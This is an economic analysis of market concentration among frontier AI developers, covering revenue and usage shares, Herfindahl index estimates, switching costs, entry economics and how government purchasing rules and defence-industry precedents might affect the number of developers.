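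Even a strict rule at the Pentagon would barely change the cloud market as a whole, which AWS and Microsoft also lead. If the Pentagon had required equal shares for the four companies from the start, AWS would have lost about $300 million over nearly four years, or about $80 million a year. That is less than a tenth of a percent of its annual sales, which passed $100 billion in 2024.

### Banks and their technology suppliers

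A rule that covers a whole industry could have more effect. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It is meant to keep them running when their technology fails, and it treats heavy reliance on a few suppliers as a risk.

Before a firm signs a contract for technology that supports a critical or important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on that supplier for other such functions. It must also weigh alternatives, including using different suppliers. The firm has to keep a register of its technology contracts and a plan for leaving the suppliers that support its critical functions. However, the act doesn't require any firm to use two suppliers. A firm "may" adopt a multi-vendor strategy, and after weighing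 the risk it can stay with one supplier.

DORA also gives EU supervisors direct oversight of the suppliers that matter most to the financial industry. In November 2025 they named the first 19, among them AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The supervisors can inspect these companies, make recommendations and impose penalties for refusing to cooperate, but they cannot cap a supplier's share of the industry's business.

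There is no published evidence yet that DORA has reduced concentration among technology suppliers, and it might not do so even if every bank diversified. Banks that spread their work over the same clouds could leave market shares unchanged, like the two agencies that split their AI spending between the same two developers. Diversifying would still change the effect of an outage. Suppose 30 banks rely on three equally large clouds, ten banks to each. An outage at one cloud would stop ten banks completely. If every bank instead spread its work evenly over all three, the same outage would stop a third of the work at all 30, and perhaps much more if the rest of a bank's systems depended on the part that had failed.

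## How concentrated frontier AI is

In late 2026, a bank that wants a second AI supplier can find another developer whose models are good enough for the job, but the number of candidates depends on the measure. Anthropic and OpenAI receive most of the publicly known revenue, four developers' models handle nearly all of large firms' AI work, and at least one developer of open-weight models trails the leaders by only a few months.

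### Revenue

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. By the end of October 2026 it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which cites the company's filing with US securities regulators.

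OpenAI's revenue is less certain. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a personal newsletter, put its run rate at about $70 billion in late November. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report of about $50 billion. Much of the gap comes from sales through partners. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that the higher figure counted those sales in full, which is how Anthropic counts its own. The $70 billion figure is therefore the fairer comparison with Anthropic's $81 billion, and it gives Anthropic 54 percent of the two firms' combined revenue. The lower figure would give it 62 percent.

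Google and Meta earn much of their return on AI through search, advertising and cloud services, so their revenue from models alone is hard to isolate.

### Who pays whom

Ramp, a company that handles card and invoice payments for US businesses, publishes a monthly index of which AI suppliers its customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8 percent of these customers paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division that makes Grok. The Decoder points out that the index counts payers and ignores how much each one spends. The index also leans heavily towards US companies and may miss businesses that get Google's Gemini as part of their office software.

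Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. The top 1 percent of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. A purchasing rule would therefore reach most of the market if these firms adopted it, and at most about a fifth if they didn't. But they are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, which probably have little interest in copying a government's rules.

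Surveys by investors give more complete market shares but contradict each other. Menlo Ventures (2025), an Anthropic investor, estimated that Anthropic had 32 percent of large firms' use of language models in mid-2025, ahead of OpenAI with 25 percent and Google with 20 percent. By December, according to Aigazine, Menlo's figures were 40 percent for Anthropic, 27 percent for OpenAI, 21 percent for Google and 8 percent for Meta. A survey from about the same time by Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, gave OpenAI around 56 percent of large firms' spending.

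Each investor thus found its own portfolio company in the lead. Both surveys could be right, because Menlo measured use, a16z measured spending, and they asked different firms. Ramp's data suggest that the lead changed later than Menlo thought. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic first passed OpenAI in Ramp's data in April 2026, with 34.4 percent of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3 percent. However, Ramp's customers include many small companies that Menlo did not survey.

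### A Herfindahl-Hirschman index for AI

Menlo's December figures are the best available for calculating an HHI, the sum of squared market shares, because they cover four developers and leave out only 4 percent of the market. The HHI is 40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 2,834, and the missing 4 percent could add at most 16 points. The other sources allow rougher estimates.

| Measure | Date | Shares in percent | HHI |
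|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms' use (Menlo Ventures) | Mid-2025 | Anthropic 32, OpenAI 25, Google 20, Meta 9, DeepSeek 1 | 2,130 to 2,300 |
| Large firms' use (Menlo Ventures) | December 2025 | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21, Meta 8 | about 2,840 |
| Large firms' spending (a16z) | Around the end of 2025 | OpenAI 56 | at least 3,140 |
| Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI only | Autumn 2026 | Anthropic 54, OpenAI 46 | about 5,030 |

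The last row overstates concentration because it leaves out every other developer, but it can be used to calculate a minimum. If the two leaders together make a fraction c of all developers' sales, they contribute c² × 5,030 points to the index. At 60 percent, that is about 1,810, just above the 1,800 at which US authorities call a market highly concentrated. The two had 67 percent of use in Menlo's December figures. Unless their joint share of sales has fallen well below that, frontier AI is highly concentrated on any of these measures.

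The trend is less clear. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the index for language model services fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. Menlo's numbers are consistent with a fall at first, since OpenAI's half of the large-firm market at the end of 2023 contributed 2,500 points on its own. But they show concentration rising again between mid-2025 and December as Anthropic pulled ahead.

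An HHI depends heavily on how the market is defined, as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, points out. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) calculated an HHI for each kind of task on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. The HHI was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. It was much lower for all tasks together, because different developers led in different tasks. An agency that needs a model for one task may therefore face a more concentrated market than the overall figure suggests.

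Application sellers, like resellers, make it harder to measure how concentrated frontier AI is. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated in its year-end report that more than half of large firms' AI spending went to applications, and many of those applications run on the same few developers' models.

### How many firms are near the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Parekh's November scoreboard shows Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 174 on the index, and Parekh calls the frontier a "two-horse race". That description leaves out Google, which accounted for a fifth of large firms' AI use a year earlier.

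Dividing a gap in scores by the rate at which the best score rises gives the gap in time. In September 2026, Epoch AI put that rate at about 14 points a year, so a developer whose best model scored 169 would be a little over four months behind. The longer the delay one accepts, the more firms count as frontier developers. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, about three months behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months. These scores cover only publicly available models, and the leading developers have stronger ones that they have not released.

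At the other extreme, Demirer and colleagues counted 85 developers with models on OpenRouter in December 2025. Of these, 75 released open-weight models, many of them modified versions of other developers' models. Only ten sold closed models, and their count had not changed since April, while the number of open-weight developers kept growing. Ten is a reasonable upper limit on the number of firms trying to build a business on selling access to their own models, though not all ten were near the frontier.

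Whether a few months' delay matters depends on the task. On OpenRouter, the median piece of text went to a model that scored 0.44 on the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues used, when the top model scored above 0.7. Spending is more concentrated in the top models than text is. Kharazian found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable lines, Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, took 69.5 percent of spending on Ramp in October 2026. A few weeks earlier, roughly the same group had processed only 45 percent of the text, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

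Few buyers have moved to open-weight models, although Demirer and colleagues estimated that these cost about 87 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark score. The open-weight share of the text that OpenRouter processed rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. (The paper's introduction puts the share below 30 percent throughout.) On Ramp, at most 6.4 percent of the businesses that buy AI use open-weight models. Chinese models had not visibly reduced OpenAI's or Anthropic's customer numbers, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

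Buyers may see differences that benchmarks miss, or they may worry about privacy and support. Open-weight models do not currently have a large share of sales, but they limit prices because many customers could switch to them if the leaders raised prices sharply. Matt Rogers, who heads the appliance maker Mill, said in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential" for AI developers.

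### Changing leaders and falling prices

The lead has changed often, which is the strongest evidence against entrenched dominance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each led the benchmark index for roughly a year. Since April 2024, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have taken the lead from one another much more often. On OpenRouter, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most used models in December existed in February. SpaceXAI is still far behind among Ramp's customers, but it gained 2.2 percentage points in October.

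A change of leader does not by itself reduce concentration. If two firms with 60 and 40 percent of a market swap places, the HHI is 5,200 before and after. Turnover shows that a leader can lose its position within months if it stops improving, and that risk gives it a reason to keep investing and hold prices down. But the firms that traded places were all already large or well funded, so turnover among them is weak evidence about whether a newcomer could join.

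Du estimates that the price of a token, the unit of text developers charge for, fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model matching GPT-4's quality fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price customers paid on OpenRouter barely changed in 2025 because they kept switching to better models.

Competition is only one possible reason for these falls, since better chips and software also make each token cheaper to produce. Du argues that price cuts became "competition-driven" in May 2024, but a statistical break in prices can't establish its cause. The frequency of price changes is better evidence. In a given week of 2025, hosts changed the price of about 10.5 percent of open-weight usage but only 0.9 percent of closed usage. So price competition was strong among companies hosting the same open-weight models, whereas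 frontier developers mostly kept a model's launch price for as long as they sold it.

In late summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced a series of price cuts. The average price per million tokens on Ramp fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early autumn, then by another 21 percent in October. Two leading developers therefore seem to be enough for price competition, at least while both are spending heavily to win customers.

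### How often buyers switch

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and studied the release of three new ones. Customers adopted each new model within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, customers switched to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the use of rival models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without visibly taking customers from other models.

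Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost $3 per million input tokens against $1.25 and scored 60.4 percent on a coding benchmark (without its extended reasoning mode) against 72.9. If models were interchangeable and customers could switch freely, they would have moved to whichever model offered the best quality for its price. Customers may have valued something the benchmark didn't measure, or they may have stayed with a tool they knew, and Fradkin's data can't separate the two. OpenRouter was also growing quickly, so a model that lost some customers to a rival might still have grown, which could hide substitution.

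Fradkin also found that four popular apps, two for coding and two for chat, each used a mix of models. This is weaker evidence of multi-homing than it looks, because the mix may come from different users picking different models. If half the programmers using a coding tool always picked Claude and the other half always picked Gemini, the app would use both.

Demirer and colleagues extended the study using firm-level data from Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. The share of firms that used a single model in a given month fell from over 75 percent to just over half. But most firms that used several models still gave one model more than 90 percent of their use. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms trying out alternatives. A 90–10 split gives an HHI of 8,200 for the firm's own usage, close to the 10,000 for a single supplier.

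The Azure data are limited as evidence about developers. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so a firm using two models often still relied on one developer. Three of the paper's four authors also worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to models.

More recent payment data cover different developers and show a rapid increase in overlap between their customers. Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 16 percent of Ramp's customers paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8 percent a year earlier. In the October 2026 figures, 44.8 percent of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, but only 56.8 percent paid for any AI. At least 28.6 percent (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) must therefore have paid both, which is half of all the businesses that buy AI. In a panel of about 1,000 larger companies that a16z cites from the data firm Yipit, around 85 percent used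 OpenAI and nearly 55 percent used Anthropic, so about 40 percent or more used both.

A company that pays two developers may still lack a backup. Kharazian suggests two explanations for the overlap: engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another, or companies may be testing a second vendor before choosing one. If companies are testing, the overlap should eventually shrink, but so far it has grown. If teams prefer different models, the company still depends on a single supplier for each job, so an outage or a price rise would hurt it almost as much as if it had only one supplier.

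Buyers don't all choose the cheapest seller, even when sellers offer the same model. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same open-weight model and found that a host with a 10 percent higher price had about 11 percent less usage. Buyers stay with more expensive hosts partly because hosts differ in speed and reliability.

### What holds customers

Opinions about the cost of switching differ widely. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls it "minimal" for coding tools. But PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written for investors, says a rival model can't easily displace Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because customers have built it deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software. It estimates that Claude Code has 54 percent of the market for coding tools in large firms.

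Both can be right about different customers. A programmer who types requests into a coding assistant can try another one the same afternoon. A company whose agents open tickets, change code and run tests overnight has to check each of those steps again if it switches. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so the work of switching holds them more than the contract does. The Pentagon had strong reasons to hurry, but it needed more than six months to move its classified work off Claude.

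Agents make it harder to switch models because small losses in fit compound over many steps. Suppose an agent completes a task in 20 steps and gets each step right 99 percent of the time. It finishes 82 percent of its tasks (0.99²⁰) without an error. If a new model is just as good in general but suits the company's prompts slightly less well and gets 98 percent of the steps right, the figure drops to 67 percent. The company can recover most of that loss by rewriting its prompts, but it first has to find out which steps fail and why.

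Stored context also makes it harder for a buyer to switch developers. Assistants keep earlier conversations, notes about each user's preferences, uploaded documents and permissions to reach other systems. A company can usually export the documents, but the new assistant will not have the information the old one had accumulated about how the company's staff work. A portability clause that covers only "data" may leave that information out.

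Bundling makes it harder for rival assistants to compete on price. In January 2025 Google stopped charging business customers about $20 a month per user for Gemini and instead included it in its office software, raising the price of a standard plan by $2. A company on that plan saves nothing by dropping Gemini, so a rival assistant has to be worth its full price. Committed-spending deals with cloud companies have a similar effect, because a customer can often count its use of Claude on Amazon's cloud towards its commitment. Developers lose some of their hold on customers when several clouds offer their models. Claude is now available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, whereas most closed models in the study by Demirer and colleagues had a single host.

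### Why so few firms build frontier models

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so the firm with the most customers can have the lowest training cost per customer. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where models are cheaper to make and easier to copy.

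The second prediction has held up well. Between late 2024 and December 2025, the number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90, and at least ten hosts offered each of 14 open-weight models. Three years later, the frontier has two leaders of similar size and a few close followers. The market may still be heading toward natural monopoly, but the leaders' revenue has grown so fast that each could pay for its own training in the meantime.

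Computing power is the largest cost. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, well above its current revenue. Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion. Only a few companies can supply capacity on this scale, and TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, so a newcomer would need the money and would also have to wait for capacity.

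Cloud companies supply much of the capacity and some of the money. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud technology, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post about the company's announcements. Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, is adding $5 billion and may add up to $20 billion more. If it invests the full $33 billion, it will get over three dollars in sales for each dollar invested.

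Without its cloud investors, Anthropic could hardly have paid for the models that overtook OpenAI's, and the market would have had one strong leader instead of two. But these partnerships also give suppliers influence over which developers stay at the frontier. Anthropic has agreements for computing capacity with Google and SpaceX, both of which sell competing models. Developers must also keep paying for computing if customers leave, so a drop in demand could push even a leading developer into a merger or a sale.

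Skilled researchers are scarce too, and large companies can remove a competitor by hiring its staff. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build models to rival OpenAI's. Less than a year later, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its employees and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection stopped competing at the frontier. The CMA investigated the hiring as a merger and cleared it in September 2024 because it found Inflection had not been a strong competitor.

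## Why more choice for buyers may not mean more developers

A buyer that can switch easily and keeps several developers under contract has protected itself, whatever happens to the rest of the market. It can change the market only if its spending is large compared with developers' sales, and even the US government accounts for only a small part of frontier AI sales. To add a developer, a buyer also has to help a newcomer cover the cost of training a competitive model.

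### How far one buyer can move the market

Take four developers with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of sales, for an HHI of 3,000. One buyer makes up a fraction b of the market and has been buying in the same proportions as everyone else. A multi-vendor requirement then makes it split its spending equally among the four. The new index is

HHI = 2,500 + 500(1 − b)²

The 2,500 is the index for four equal firms. The 500 is the sum of the squared gaps between each firm's share and 25 percent (225 + 25 + 25 + 225). The rule shrinks every gap by the fraction b, so it multiplies the 500 by (1 − b)².

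A rule adopted by a buyer with 5 percent of the market lowers the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from 3,000 to 2,951, and one adopted by a buyer with 30 percent lowers it to 2,745. Even a rule that covered every buyer could not lower it below 2,500. A market needs at least six firms to fall below 1,800, the threshold for high concentration.

### The US government's share

Federal records don't separate payments for frontier models from other AI work, so b has to be estimated. In *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Dawson, Denford and Desouza (2026) counted $7.2 billion that agencies had committed to AI contracts, and $91.8 billion in potential value if the contracts ran to their limits. The contracts date from September 2023 to March 2026 (Brookings, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, 2026), so the $7.2 billion averages about $2.9 billion a year.

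By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together had sales of about $150 billion a year. If every federal AI dollar had gone to a frontier developer, b would be about 2 percent. Most of the money probably went to other vendors first, because those with the largest totals were contractors such as Palantir, MITRE and Booz Allen Hamilton. These contractors may pass on only part of it to developers.

The totals depend heavily on what counts as AI. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) reports $5.6 billion in federal commitments over three years, an average of $1.9 billion a year, while Dawson and colleagues report $675 million for 2024. Even GovWin's average is just over 1 percent of the two developers' current sales.

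The share was larger at the end of the contract data because developers had less revenue then. Anthropic's revenue run rate had just passed $19 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), and The Information reported $25 billion for OpenAI in February. The $2.9 billion a year would be 6.5 percent of that combined $44 billion, again if all of it had reached developers.

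Anthropic's own forecast is more direct evidence. In court filings that month, its head of public sector expected more than $500 million in recurring revenue from public-sector customers in 2026 (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, 2026). That was roughly 3 percent of the company's run rate at the time and would be less than 1 percent of October's run rate of $81 billion.

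Pooling buyers would raise b. The table applies the formula to several groups, assuming a $150 billion market and a five-year life for the existing contracts.

| Buyers covered by the rule | Share of the market | HHI (3,000 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, if all current AI spending reached developers | 2% | about 2,980 |
| Federal agencies, if they spent the full $91.8 billion over five years | 12% | about 2,890 |
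| Five customers as large as Anthropic's top five | 25% | about 2,780 |
| The 1 percent of businesses that spend the most on AI | 80% | 2,520 |

The third row uses figures from the research firm Sacra, which reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than a tenth. By the third quarter, their share had fallen to 21 percent. Some of these customers are probably software or cloud companies that resell Claude, so their purchases depend on what their own customers want.

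A rule's effect also depends on who writes it. The Defense Department holds 98.9 percent of the potential value that Dawson and colleagues counted, leaving about $1 billion for all other agencies combined. The budget office's portability terms don't cover AI in national security systems, so they may exclude much of that value.

The government's share could still grow. More than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had adopted the department's internal AI portal by May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Serving them would cost about $255 million a year at the $16.32 per employee per month that the median business on Ramp spends, and $159 billion a year at the $10,200 per employee per month that the heaviest-spending firms pay. The higher figure exceeds Anthropic's and OpenAI's current combined annual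 sales. Federal spending is far below that, but the government's share depends on how intensively officials use AI as well as on how many use it.

A small buyer can have more effect if it doesn't split its money equally. Suppose a buyer with 5 percent of the market buys only from the smallest of the four developers. The index falls to about 2,830, a drop of 170 points instead of 49. If the buyer instead buys only from a fifth developer with no previous sales, the index falls to about 2,730. But the buyer would have to use a weaker model for all its work, which few agencies would accept, and the fifth developer would have to survive on 5 percent of the market.

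### How many developers sales can support

A simple rule for how many firms survive compares what they earn with what it costs to stay in business. If n equal firms share total yearly sales S, and each keeps a fraction m of its sales after the cost of serving customers, each earns mS/n. It stays only if that covers its fixed yearly cost F, which for a frontier developer is mostly research and training. So the largest number that can survive is

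n = mS/F

With m = 0.5, S = $150 billion and F = $15 billion, five firms survive. If a portability mandate makes developers compete harder on price, so that m falls to 0.4, and customers buy enough extra to keep total sales at $150 billion, only four survive, even though buyers have got what the rule promised them.

With the same numbers, each additional developer needs F/m, or $30 billion a year in sales. Current federal AI spending is about a tenth of that, and moving it from one existing developer to another does not increase S.

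These round numbers are close to the real ones. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, at about 44 percent in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. If the gross margin stayed at 44 percent, about a third of revenue went to other costs, or roughly $22 billion a year. Putting m = 0.44 and F = $22 billion into the rule gives about three firms.

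That is a rough check at best. Some of the $22 billion pays for sales staff, which a smaller firm would not need, and S leaves out what Google and others earn from their models. The rule also assumes that developers fund themselves from sales. Google and Meta can pay for training out of advertising, and Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors, by Mowshowitz's count, and still had $131 billion of it. Firms with that kind of funding can stay at the frontier for years even when the formula predicts they will leave.

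### When a bigger market doesn't add firms

If sales double to $300 billion and F stays at $15 billion, the rule gives ten developers. If F also doubles, it still gives five. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the economist John Sutton, explains why fixed costs rise with sales in some industries. When the fixed cost is a factory of a standard size, a larger market has room for more factories and more firms. When firms can spend on improving the product, or on persuading customers that it is better, a larger market gives each firm more to gain by outspending the others, so fixed costs rise too.

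Sutton studied 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Where firms advertised little, as with flour and canned vegetables, larger markets could be much less concentrated. For heavily advertised products such as breakfast cereals, the leading firms kept large shares even in the biggest markets.

One of Sutton's models gives a formula. Customers buy whichever product offers the most quality for its price, and a 1 percent improvement in quality raises a firm's fixed cost by γ percent. Once the market is large, the number of firms satisfies

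(n − 1)²/n = γ/2

Market size does not appear in the formula for n, the number of firms the market can support. If γ is 4, n is about 3.7, so three firms survive whether the market is worth $150 billion or $1.5 trillion. If γ is 10, six survive, because improving quality is so expensive that firms do less of it and more of them can afford to compete.

Frontier AI has fit this pattern so far. In March 2026, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the company had spent over $10 billion on training and running its models and had taken in just over $5 billion in revenue (The Times of India, *Anthropic takes US government to court*, 2026). Seven months later, the company's sales had more than quadrupled, its commitments for future computing ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it still shared the lead with one other firm. A chip shortage, or the years a newcomer needs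 to catch up, could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that Sutton's mechanism is at work.

If spending races between developers drive concentration, the most useful purchasing rule might be to buy the cheapest model that meets the buyer's stated needs, as agencies did with mainframes under the Brooks Act. If most buyers of AI did this, a slightly better model would win fewer extra sales, and developers would have less reason to outspend one another. But private buyers put most of their money into the top models, and the president's 2026 memorandum tells the military and the intelligence agencies to bring in the most advanced ones. Such an instruction encourages developers to keep outspending one another, even when it asks for several vendors.

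### Whether lock-in keeps newcomers out

Portability mandates are based on the idea that switching costs protect incumbents. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer reached a more mixed view in their survey of the theory, *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). They concluded that lock-in discourages rivals from competing for each other's customers, and usually weakens competition and raises prices. But it can help a newcomer that wants only a small part of the market.

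Suppose an incumbent has 80 locked-in customers, and another 20 are choosing for the first time. Serving each customer costs $10, each will pay up to $18, and the incumbent must charge everyone the same price. The incumbent earns most by charging $18, which makes $8 on each of its 80 customers, even though a newcomer can then charge $17 and take the other 20. The newcomer earns $140 before fixed costs, so it survives if those are $100.

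After a portability mandate frees the 80 locked-in customers, the two firms compete for everyone and the price falls towards $10. The newcomer can't cover its $100 fixed cost and leaves. The mandate would help a different newcomer that can serve customers for $7 each but has a fixed cost of $250. Under lock-in, it would earn only $200 from the 20 unattached customers, so it would stay out. Under the mandate, it can charge just under $10, win all 100 customers and earn nearly $300, which covers its fixed cost.

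A frontier developer resembles the second newcomer, because revenue from a small niche can't cover its fixed cost. So portability probably makes entry easier for a firm with a clearly better or cheaper model, although in the example that firm then takes the whole market. For a firm that is only as good as the incumbent, the portability rule may remove the high prices it relied on.

### Defence mergers under a dominant buyer

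Suppliers can become more concentrated even when one buyer accounts for most of the demand, as happened in the US defence industry. The Pentagon is the main customer in many defence markets and the only one in some, yet the five largest contractors' share of its contract spending rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000. During that decade, Northrop bought Grumman, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta, Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon took over Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments' defence business.

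The Pentagon had encouraged this. At a dinner in 1993, the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, urged executives to combine their companies because budget cuts would endanger many of them. The cuts were about to lower S in the entry rule, but not F.

*The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) compared 97 categories of goods and services from 1985 to 2001 to find out how the mergers affected government purchasing. The same merger affected some categories far more than others. In guided missiles, Lockheed had 21.6 percent of sales and Martin Marietta 4.9 percent, so their merger alone would add about 210 points to the HHI. In weapons, Martin Marietta had 20.7 percent and Lockheed almost nothing, so the merger would add less than one point.

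Carril and Duggan used these predicted increases to isolate the effect of the mergers, because an index can also rise when one firm gets better than the rest. As a check, they ran the same test on a proposed merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the Justice Department blocked with the Pentagon's support. The categories that would have become more concentrated under that deal did not show the same changes.

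A merger of two firms with 10 percent of the market each adds 200 points to the concentration index. One estimate is that an increase of that size raised the share of money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. It also moved about 5 percent of spending from fixed-price contracts to cost-plus contracts, in which the government covers the supplier's costs and adds a fee. Cost-plus contracts had averaged 15 percent of spending. Federal officials consider both cost-plus contracts and uncompeted awards risky.

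The government's costs did not visibly rise, though. Spending in the categories that the mergers affected most fell relative to the others, and agencies modified fewer of those contracts after signing them. Among 194 large weapons programmes, costs followed similar trends at merged companies and at others. An earlier draft, Carril and Duggan (2018), ruled out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points in yearly cost growth at the merged firms' programmes.

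The main data contain no quantities or unit prices, so lower spending could mean that the Pentagon bought less. If the mergers also let rivals charge more, a comparison between merged firms and their rivals would miss that effect. Carril and Duggan's explanation is that a customer this large, which suppliers expect to deal with again, can hold prices down even when few sellers are left.

That is encouraging for the Pentagon, but it is little evidence that buying power can keep the number of suppliers high. The Pentagon influenced the number of contractors through the size of its budget and its role in merger reviews. The government could still oppose a merger between frontier AI developers, but it buys far too little to determine how many developers the market can support.

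### Early revenue for newcomers

Government orders mattered most to new suppliers when the government was a large part of the market, as it was for chips in the early 1960s. Frontier AI contracts are small by comparison. The Pentagon's July 2025 awards to four developers had a ceiling of $200 million each (Breaking Defense, 2025), and the work was to run for two years (The Decoder, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*).

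A newcomer that won such a contract and used all of it would have $100 million a year in sales. At a 50 percent margin, that leaves $50 million, or a third of 1 percent of a $15 billion fixed cost.

A contract might help more by reassuring investors. Rao's court declaration describes the reverse, in which investors leave a company that is losing customers, and customers avoid one that is struggling to raise money. Reflection AI, a startup, was among the seven firms that signed AI deals with the Pentagon in May 2026, and the endorsement may help it raise its next round. But investors had already put $2 billion into Reflection the year before.

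Federal money could more easily sustain developers that don't try to match the leaders. If a model several months behind the frontier costs $1 billion a year to develop, the whole federal AI budget of $2.9 billion, at the same 50 percent margin, could sustain one such developer. A government that valued a domestic supplier of open-weight models could reasonably pay for that, but doing so wouldn't add a frontier developer.

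### Conditions that reach beyond the contract

Eyre's Vanderbilt paper proposes nondiscrimination rules as a way around the small size of government purchases. A cloud company that sells to the government would have to treat other firms as well as it treats its own AI business. Eyre expects that if every bidder has to promise this, the promise may become normal in the industry. Such a rule could reach a developer that never sells to the government, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do federal work and also rent computing to AI companies.

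In the entry rule, nondiscrimination affects F, the fixed cost. If fair access to computing cut an independent developer's fixed cost from $15 billion to $12 billion, the number of firms would rise from five to six without any change in who buys what. The $3 billion reduction is only an illustration, because no one has measured how much cloud companies' own preferences add to rivals' costs.

A supplier will agree to such a condition only if refusing would cost it more than agreeing. If a company makes 2 percent of its sales to the federal government at a 50 percent margin, its profit on those sales equals 1 percent of its total revenue. It would be better off refusing a condition that cost it more than that in the rest of its business.

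Anthropic's break with the Pentagon is the closest thing to a test. Its executives estimated that the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work alone, and "multiple billions" if other customers also pulled back. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one financial technology firm halved a $10 million contract. The executives had reason to stress the damage because they were asking a court for relief, but the filings still suggest that federal decisions can influence private buyers who have no duty to follow them. But by the end of October, the company's revenue run rate had risen from $19 billion to $81 billion. The government may have slowed that growth, but it didn't come close to making refusal unaffordable.

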